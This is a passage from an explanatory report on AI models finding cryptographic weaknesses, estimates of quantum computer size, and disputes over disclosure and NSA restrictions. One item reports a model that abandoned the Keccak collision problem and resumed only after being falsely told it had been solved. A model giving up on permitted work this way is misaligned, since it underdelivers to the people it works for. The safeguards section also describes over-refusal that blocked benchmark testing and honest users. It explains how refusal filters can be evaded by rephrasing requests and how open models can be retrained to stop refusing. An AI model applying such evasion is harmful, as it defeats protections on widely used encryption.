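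More time mainly helped the model carry out attacks. Given 16 hours instead of two, Mythos 5 solved 57 tasks among the 142 schemes it had failed before. In about 49 of those 57 tasks, it had already found the weakness during the two-hour run. This suggests the two-hour scores understate what a determined attacker could do with the same model. The tests also left out GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 because their safeguards blocked the work.

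The models may have done better on schemes with known breaks because they had read about the attacks in training. To check this, the researchers used AIMer, a Korean signature scheme whose best attack appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. AIMer is easier to attack the more times the attacker sees the same secret used, each time with a different public value. The published attack needs 11 such uses. Some models found a simpler method of their own that worked with 25, but none succeeded with 15 or 11.

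Progress has still been fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, broke nine of the 49 schemes with known breaks. Opus 4.6 broke 30 and Mythos 5 broke 42.

Later models have found other real design flaws. On 20 November the Chinese AI company MiniMax reported that an internal model had produced practical attacks on several of the full-strength schemes. The model found collisions in the hash function Waterfall-256 in 0.045 seconds on one processor core. For LOCKER, a post-quantum scheme, it shrank a table needed for the attack from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes and recovered the shared secret in two seconds.

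NIST rejected all these schemes years ago, and few people had studied them closely. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) found the same pattern in recent research papers. Naskrecki used an AI workflow to show that eight published constructions fail at their stated settings or don't meet their claims, but each failure came from how the designers had used a hard problem rather than from the problem itself.

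### Do attacks on shortened ciphers predict full breaks?

A faster attack on a shortened version of a cipher is weak evidence that the full cipher will be broken. According to Fluri and colleagues, the best attacks on AES before July took about 2^16 operations at five rounds, 2^40 at six and 2^100 at seven, so the seventh round multiplied the work by about 2^60. Mythos Preview has since cut the seven-round attack to about 2^90 operations. If an eighth round multiplied the work by 2^60 again, the attack would take 2^150 operations, far more than trying all 2^128 keys.

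Cryptographers first attacked seven rounds of AES-128 in 2000. They have made that attack much faster since then, but the published attacks on more rounds are barely faster than trying every key.

A new technique can remove a security margin much more suddenly. Early in 2005, the best published attack on the hash function SHA-1 covered 53 of its 80 rounds. That February, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced an attack on all 80. An attack that reaches more rounds than before is therefore a better warning sign than a speed-up.

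Wang and Yu also contributed to *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which used teams of AI agents to attack shortened versions of Keccak, the design behind SHA-3, and hash functions built from AES-128. The AI usage for all thirteen results cost less than $1,000, not counting the computers that ran the attacks.

One result solved a public challenge, open since 2011, to find a collision in six-round Keccak, by cutting the work from about 2^80 to 2^49. The model had stopped working on the problem and resumed only after a researcher falsely told it that somebody had already solved it. Another result cut the work of finding a collision in a seven-round AES hash from 2^56 to 2^32, which a laptop can manage, but the attack works only if the attacker can choose the hash's starting value. In a related setting, the agents extended practical attacks from five rounds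 to six.

The extra round deserves attention, but Liu and colleagues stress that their results measure security margins and don't reveal a weakness in full SHA-3 or AES-128. Some other ciphers have much smaller margins. The best attack on PRESENT-80, an international standard for small devices, already covers 29 of its 31 rounds, although it takes 2^78.9 operations, close to the 2^80 needed to try every key.

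Public-key schemes have no rounds to count, but attacks on short RSA keys help predict the work needed to break longer ones. Those predictions hold unless someone finds a better method, which may threaten every key size at once.

### How often have schemes failed before?

Three well-known failures came with very different amounts of warning:

| Scheme | Introduced | First serious warning | Practical break |
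|---|---|---|---|
| MD5, a hash function | 1992 | 1996 | 2004 |
| SHA-1, a hash function | 1995 | 2005 | 2017 |
| SIKE, a post-quantum key exchange | 2011 (underlying design) | None for the scheme itself | 2022 |

Users of SHA-1 had 12 years between the theoretical break and the first collision. SIKE had reached the fourth round of NIST's post-quantum competition when two mathematicians used a theorem from 1997 to break it. Anthropic notes that the mathematicians' attack took an hour on a laptop.

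The benchmark's collection includes 183 schemes from NIST's competitions, and practical attacks were already known for 51 of them (28%). The share is much lower among schemes that advanced further. About 36 schemes, counting the winners, reached the final round or got past the second round of a longer competition, and practical attacks are known for only two of these (about 6%), SIKE and the signature scheme Rainbow. The recent AI attacks on SpoC, KINDI, Waterfall and LOCKER fit this pattern, because none of those schemes got past the second round.

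We can estimate a crude yearly rate from the three failures above and five schemes that have lasted for decades: RSA, McEliece, elliptic curves, AES and SHA-2. These eight schemes were exposed to attack for a combined 233 years, counting each one until its practical break or until 2026. Three breaks in that time is about 1.3% per scheme per year. If the rumours about elliptic curves are right, a fourth break raises the rate to 1.7%.

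The historical rate of breaks depends heavily on which schemes are counted, and almost all of the data come from a time when only people looked for attacks. AI should raise the rate at first by exposing flaws that people missed. The rate might later fall for the schemes that survive, since each failed search by a stronger model is some evidence that no easy attack exists.

### How large would a quantum computer have to be?

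A quantum computer's basic units, physical qubits, make errors too often to run Shor's algorithm directly. The machine has to combine many of them into each logical qubit so that it can detect and correct errors. Estimates of how many physical qubits are needed therefore depend on the hardware's error rate, its speed and which qubits can interact.

Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. They assumed a flat grid where each qubit interacts only with its neighbours and one operation in a thousand goes wrong. Craig Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (2025) cut the estimate to under a million on the same assumptions. The estimate fell twentyfold in six years, equivalent to halving about every 17 months.

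Several estimates from 2026 are far lower, mostly because they assume different hardware:

| Target | Year | Hardware assumed | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | 2019 | Superconducting, flat grid | 20 million | 8 hours |
| RSA-2048 | 2025 | Superconducting, flat grid | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| RSA-2048 | 2026 | Superconducting, long-range links | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
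| RSA-2048 | 2026 | Neutral atoms | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| RSA-2048 | 2026 | Cat qubits | About 23,000 | 3.14 days |
| 256-bit curve | 2026 | Superconducting, flat grid | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| 256-bit curve | 2026 | Cat qubits | Up to 30,000 | 1 hour |

The third row is a design called Pinnacle. Google's *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that each qubit in Pinnacle needs links to ten others, including distant ones, and that nobody has simulated the design's error correction extensively. Such a machine might be harder to build than a larger one with a simpler layout.

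Cat qubits are superconducting circuits designed to make bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error, extremely rare. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) assumes that each qubit has a bit flip about once a century, which is rare enough to ignore. If bit flips occurred about once an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. A larger machine would be faster, factoring the same number in 1.25 hours with about 611,000 cat qubits.

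Even the more conventional estimates are optimistic about defective qubits. Ivezic (2026) notes in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that Gidney's 2025 figure assumes a grid with none. A real chip will have some, so it will need spare qubits.

Quantum computers would probably break elliptic-curve cryptography before RSA. Gidney's method for RSA-2048 needs 1,399 logical qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, the three-qubit operations that account for most of the running time. Google's method for a 256-bit curve needs about 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, roughly 70 times fewer gates than Gidney's.

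Present machines are much smaller than an attack would require. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates that a neutral-atom machine would need 10,000 to 26,000 qubits to attack a 256-bit curve. Experiments have trapped more than 6,000 atoms at once, but have demonstrated error-corrected computing with no more than 500. As an illustration, if the number of usable qubits doubled every year, it would take nearly six years to get from 500 to 26,000. The machine would also have to keep its errors low throughout a long calculation.

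### How AI could bring that date forward

In that example, halving the number of qubits an attack needs would save a year of hardware growth. People and AI systems are already working on such reductions. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest to improve the circuit that adds two points on an elliptic curve, which is the most resource-intensive part of Shor's algorithm for such curves. The contest targeted the curve Bitcoin uses, which is the same size as P-256.

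Participants and their AI agents published each improvement after an automatic check, so others could build on it. The score was the number of logical qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates, and the winning circuits more than halved Google's score. A separate design reduced the count to 813 qubits. These results cover one component, so they don't halve the size of the whole computer.

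Other teams improved the attack in the same months. Gamble and Roetteler (2026), of the quantum computing company IonQ, reduced the whole calculation to about 40 million Toffoli gates with 1,450 logical qubits, compared with 70 million gates for Google's version with that many qubits. With so many people working on the problem, it is hard to say how much of the progress is due to AI.

AI agents have also helped check the theory. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs of quantum attacks on RSA-2048 and P-256. The RSA-2048 attack uses about 6,190 logical qubits, far more than Gidney's newer design needs, and the theorem assumes noiseless hardware. Proofs like this leave little doubt that the attack would work on a suitable machine, but they don't show when anyone will build one.

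There is less evidence for AI's effect on error correction. *AI is accelerating arrival of Q-Day* (2026), by the consultancy PwC, credits AI with helping to reduce the resources an attack needs. One example is AlphaQubit, a neural network that Google DeepMind published in 2024. It made about 30% fewer errors than a fast standard method when working out which qubits had gone wrong, but it was too slow to keep up with a superconducting chip.

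### From a single date to a yearly chance

Mosca's rule needs a date for the attack, which nobody knows. A yearly chance of a break better reflects that uncertainty. If the chance is 5% a year, the chance of ten years without a break is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of a break in that time is about 40%. The next table repeats this calculation for model weights that stay valuable for two years and medical chats that stay sensitive for twenty, adding a year to each for replacing the encryption. All the yearly chances are illustrative.

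| Chance of a break each year | Weights (3 years) | Any ten-year period | Medical chats (21 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 19% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 66% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 89% |
| 20% | 49% | 89% | 99% |

A 5% chance per year is plausible. Someone who depends on four schemes, and would be harmed if any one of them failed, faces about that risk at the crude historical rate of 1.3% per scheme per year, provided the failures are independent.

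The annual chance of a break probably won't stay constant, because both AI and quantum computers are improving. If it started at 2% and rose by two percentage points each year, the cumulative chance would be 12% over three years but 69% over ten. The estimated risk to long-lived secrets therefore depends much more on assumptions about the 2030s than the risk to model weights does.

A delay would affect the two kinds of data differently. At 5% a year, taking five years instead of one to replace the encryption would raise the risk to the last vulnerable weights from 14% to 30%, but the risk to the last vulnerable medical chat only from 66% to 72%. The greater harm to patients is that they would have sent four more years of chats under the old encryption, each with a high chance of becoming readable if someone had recorded it.

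### A break may already have happened

All these calculations count from today and assume that no attack exists yet. But the public learns of an attack only when someone publishes it or gets caught using it. IBM's researchers knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, when they were designing the cipher DES, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academic cryptographers published the technique around 1990.

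Suppose the chance of a break is 5% a year and each break stays secret for five years. At any given moment, there would be about a 23% chance that somebody already had an attack the public didn't know about. The chance is higher for elliptic curves, because governments and AI companies have confirmed an undisclosed weakness in some encryption now in use, and the public clues suggest it is in those curves. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about how much the attack costs and who can afford it.

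An attack method may not stay secret for long once others know that it exists. In March 2026, Google withheld its quantum circuits for attacking elliptic curves and published only a cryptographic proof that they worked. By June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) had described an independent design that needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates.

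### What experts expect

People who expect early breaks mostly point to the pace of AI research. In July Anthropic wrote that many ciphers in use have had less scrutiny than they deserve, and that models may soon find weaknesses in them. Aaronson saw no imminent danger in the lattice results, but said he couldn't entirely dismiss rumours of worse discoveries at a time when "decades of mathematical research happen in weeks".

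Matthew Green expects symmetric ciphers to remain secure. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026), he argues that breaking them would take entirely new techniques, which AI had not yet shown, and that AI could also help to design stronger ciphers. He also thinks AI has arrived at a good time for public-key encryption, because organisations are already replacing the older schemes. That timing would not help if every usable public-key problem turned out to be easy to solve. Symmetric encryption would still work, but strangers could no longer agree on a key over an open channel.

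These views conflict less than they seem to, because the optimism is mainly about symmetric ciphers and the worry mainly about public-key schemes.

The disagreement about quantum computers is sharper. In *Cryptopocalypse*, Recht (2026) points out that RSA is still in use 32 years after Shor's discovery and that no quantum computer has factored a number larger than 15. He doesn't expect quantum computers to threaten encryption. The NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse rejects this as a reason to wait. Martin quotes him as saying in December that the agency's deadlines "aren't optional".

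Quantum hardware has taken far longer than its promoters hoped, as Recht says. But the largest number factored so far is a poor measure of progress, because a quantum computer can't factor large numbers until its error correction works, and it may advance quickly after that. Gidney estimates that breaking a 1,024-bit key takes 742 logical qubits and breaking a 2,048-bit key takes 1,399, so the longer key could be broken soon after the shorter one.

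Few numerical forecasts exist. In a 2024 survey of 32 experts for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, the average chance of a quantum computer breaking RSA-2048 within ten years was between 19% and 34%, depending on how the answers were interpreted. Spread evenly over the decade, that is about 2% to 4% a year. The total risk to RSA and elliptic curves is probably higher now, because the survey predates the sharp fall in qubit estimates and the AI attacks of 2026, and it didn't ask about attacks run on ordinary computers.

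## Who should search for attacks, and what should be published?

In 2026, AI companies withheld attacks that someone might use against real data and published the rest. That rule is sensible for the details of an attack, but hiding the name of the affected scheme is harder to justify, because its users can't judge their risk without it. Who gets to decide what is published is also in dispute, since the NSA is reportedly considering rules that would let it see important findings first.

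### Three ways of handling a discovery

| | HAWK | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who heard first | HAWK's designers, in June | Outside cryptographers, from 16 November | The US government, on undisclosed dates |
| What the public got | The full attack, on 28 July | The full papers, on 30 November | A warning on 2 December, without the method or the scheme's name |
| Who could use the attack on real data | Nobody, because nobody had deployed HAWK | Nobody, because it needs an impossibly large quantum computer | Unknown |
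| Remedy | Withdraw the scheme | None needed yet | Move to post-quantum cryptography |

HAWK was the easiest case because its designers could check the attack and no users had to replace anything. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026), Anthropic also asked outside academics to validate the results and gave advance copies to government and industry partners. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, a blog post from the security company Entrust, Wetmore (2026) takes HAWK's withdrawal as a sign that NIST's evaluation process works.

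The lattice attack was safe to publish too, but it concerned schemes that billions of connections already use. The two-week delay gave cryptographers time to estimate how much computing power the attack would need, so their assessment came out on the same day as the papers. But the delay also gave rumours time to spread. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees and claims from researchers who said they had seen the findings. By 28 November the exchange Coinbase was responding to rumours of a fast method for factoring large numbers. Aaronson, who had blogged that he'd heard something was coming, asked why Anthropic didn't release the paper once the rumours began.

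OpenAI and Anthropic consulted the government on "what to disclose and when" about the undisclosed weaknesses. Some companies learned more than the public did. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's Matthew Prince as writing, "No, we can't give you all the details yet."

In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) calls the process "messy and confusing" and blames the missing details for increasingly dire speculation. Bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the companies and the US government then coordinated their statements of 5 December to calm people.

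### The title that leaked through its hash

Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had received an advance briefing on the lattice results, posted a hash of the main paper's title. The hash concealed the title, but he could reveal it later, and anyone could then hash it to confirm that he had known it when he posted.

Although a good hash function can't be reversed, anyone can check a guess by hashing it and comparing the digests. Aaronson recounts that Michael DeBono used the AI models Gemini and Fable to propose plausible titles until one matched. Every character had to be right, because a nearly correct title produces an unrelated digest.

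A long digest doesn't hide an input that is easy to guess. If there were a trillion plausible titles, a computer testing a billion per second could try them all in about 17 minutes. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding 32 random bytes to the title before hashing it and keeping those bytes secret until the reveal.

The title didn't reveal the method, but it let Aaronson explain, before he had seen the paper, which problems the algorithm solved and roughly how fast. That kind of information can help a rival by showing which problem is worth months of computing. It may especially help AI models. The model that found the six-round Keccak collision, for example, resumed work only after a researcher falsely told it that somebody had already succeeded.

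The December warnings revealed information in the same way. The NSA couldn't tell operators what to replace without hinting at what was weak, and outsiders quickly used its guidance to single out 256-bit elliptic curves.

### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

CIRG, the group that assessed the lattice papers, appeared during these rumours. Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that Stephen Weis, the Anthropic researcher who factored RSA-896, drew attention to the group on X. Weis then clarified that CIRG was independent of Anthropic and that he hadn't meant his post as an announcement.

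CIRG advises on how to disclose a break, tell the people affected and prepare for future breaks. Its 21 members include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, Nadia Heninger of UC San Diego and Chris Peikert of Michigan. They serve in a personal capacity. None lists an affiliation with Anthropic or OpenAI, and none is at a Chinese institution.

Many members are lattice specialists, and one, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. They are well qualified to judge an attack on those schemes, but some also have a professional stake in the outcome. A larger weakness is that the group can assess only what a laboratory chooses to share. When Otto wrote, the group's website contained no rules for choosing incidents and no claim to formal authority.

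CIRG also wants laboratories to report their failed attacks and the effort behind each one. The effort matters because a failed attack is stronger evidence of security when the search was more likely to find a flaw. Suppose cryptographers think there is a 20% chance that a scheme has a flaw AI could find. A search that finds nothing lowers that chance to about 5% if it would have caught such a flaw 80% of the time, but only to 18% if it would have caught it 10% of the time.

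This request conflicts with keeping successful attacks secret. If a laboratory lists every major scheme that resisted its attacks, readers can infer from the omissions which ones it broke. The laboratory may therefore have to delay complete reports until it can name the broken schemes.

### The case for open research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues for continuing to search for attacks. She writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that confidence in a scheme should come from its ability to withstand scrutiny, not from an absence of attacks. Decades of open research and peer review made modern cryptography strong, and she sees AI as a new tool for testing schemes and building better ones.

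She supports holding back publication of findings that threaten systems in use while experts assess them and prepare a response. But she doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories, so she doesn't expect slowing legitimate research to stop adversaries from making them. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her article in their joint statement to explain why they look for weaknesses.

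Goldwasser also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) reports that she presents this technology as one way to protect data during processing. Her commercial interest is a reason to treat that recommendation cautiously, but her argument about research doesn't depend on it.

There is good evidence that other people will find the same flaws. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), a separate team used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route. OpenAI and Anthropic independently found weaknesses in current encryption. The Chinese company MiniMax has also reported practical attacks by an internal model, though only on schemes that NIST had rejected.

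Publishing also helps because people often don't replace a weak scheme until someone demonstrates an attack. Researchers published collisions in the hash function MD5 in 2004, but some certificate authorities were still using it in 2008. That year, another team used a collision to create a fake authority certificate that browsers trusted, and the affected authority promptly stopped using MD5. The team withheld details of its improved collision method for several months, which gave defenders time to respond before attackers could copy it.

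A laboratory could do something similar for elliptic curves. An independent group could pick a random public key on a 192-bit curve and ask the laboratory for the private key. The ordinary attack takes about 2^96 steps, which is far out of reach. If the rumoured cube-root attack exists and needs no huge preparation, it would take about 2^64 steps, which a well-funded laboratory could manage. A correct key would show that the weakness is real without revealing how to exploit it. It would also confirm which kind of scheme is affected, something the companies have so far refused to do.

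### What secrecy can achieve

The case for withholding an attack is strongest when the scheme it breaks is widely used. An attacker can use a published method immediately, while replacing the scheme takes years. Publication would also let anyone who had recorded encrypted traffic decrypt it, if they had the resources to run the attack.

Secrecy gives less protection against leading states. If an attack is as expensive as rumoured, these states are among the few that could afford it, and among the most likely to find or steal the method. But secrecy can still delay cheaper versions, because once a method is public, thousands of researchers and their AI agents can work on improving it, as participants in the ECDSA.Fail contest did with each other's quantum circuits.

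The delay may be short. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that applies to cryptanalysis, a Chinese laboratory could match an American one's capabilities in about three months. Even OpenAI and Anthropic don't expect to finish moving their systems until mid-2027, and government deadlines are years later.

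A 90-day lead is therefore far too short to protect the whole migration, and is better used to get defenders to start it. The laboratory could withhold the method but name the affected scheme and the approximate resources an attack would need, which would help defenders choose what to replace first. Naming the scheme would also help rivals choose a target, but less so now that public clues already point to 256-bit curves.

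### Two companies and one government

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) warns that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming "the private holding" of two laboratories and the officials they consult. That cryptography protects people everywhere. Britain's NCSC learned of the discovery through classified channels, but a hospital in a country without such access has only the public statements.

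The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. Its public call for faster migration is evidence that it takes defence seriously, since migration would make any attack less useful. But the agency could secure American systems and still use an attack on traffic it has already collected from other countries.

Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006 with the NSA's support, is a precedent for this concern (see Kostyuk and Landau, 2022). It used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, and anyone who knew a secret number relating them could observe a little of the generator's output and predict the rest, including future encryption keys. Documents leaked in 2013 led to widespread suspicion that the NSA had planted this back door, and NIST withdrew the generator the next year.

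A mathematical weakness is more dangerous to keep secret than that kind of back door, because anyone who finds the weakness can exploit it, while only someone with the secret number could easily use the back door. An agency that stays silent about a weakness risks its rivals finding it too.

### The restrictions the NSA is considering

Nobody has published an official proposal to restrict this research. However, Geo News cites two anonymous sources who say the NSA has shared proposed rules with AI companies. They include:

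- US security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work;
- a first look for the NSA at any significant finding in AI-backed code-breaking;
- limits on what commercial users can do with AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Its sources also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The claim that research paused is better supported than any account of who ordered it.

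OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that code-breaking is a "huge national security issue" and that the government is right to decide "who sees what when". Soghoian told Reuters that the effort is bound to fail because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and foreign companies would carry on with the research.

In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, Castro (2026) argues that limiting the search for vulnerabilities could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Early access to findings for a short, fixed period would do much less damage than halting research. An open-ended right to review findings could become a right to suppress them, which would leave CIRG with nothing to assess.

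The clearance rule would also exclude many of the people best able to check the work, because the US normally gives clearances only to its own citizens. Reuters reports that if the government classified the results, some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work. At least five of CIRG's 21 members work at institutions outside the United States, as do several of HAWK's designers.

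### Safeguards on public models

OpenAI and Anthropic say they are strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They haven't explained how the safeguards work. In general, a company can train a model to refuse certain requests or use a separate filter to block them.

Such safeguards would reduce a real danger. The person who led the HAWK project was not a lattice expert, and the attack cost about $100,000 to find. Without safeguards, a small group with similar funding could try the same approach on a scheme that is already in use.

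But cryptanalysis is hard to separate from ordinary mathematics. The most computationally intensive step in the HAWK attack is finding short vectors in a lattice. A student might ask for help with that, and so might a designer choosing safe key sizes. An attacker could remove every mention of encryption and present the step as a problem in algebra.

Even an accurate filter would block many honest users. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations about cryptography is malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of the malicious ones and 1% of the rest. It would block about 105 honest conversations for every malicious one.

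Safeguards have already kept Fluri and colleagues from testing GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, so their benchmark can't show how dangerous those two models are. A strict filter could also hinder defenders who use AI to review cryptographic code, because looking for a signature-forgery flaw like the one in wolfSSL resembles planning a forgery.

Safeguards also work only on models that a company controls. Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it to stop refusing, so the protection lasts only until open models become good enough at cryptanalysis. Until then, companies could reduce the burden on honest researchers by giving vetted cryptographers access to less restricted models. If that access depended on US clearance, though, most of the world's cryptographers would still be excluded.
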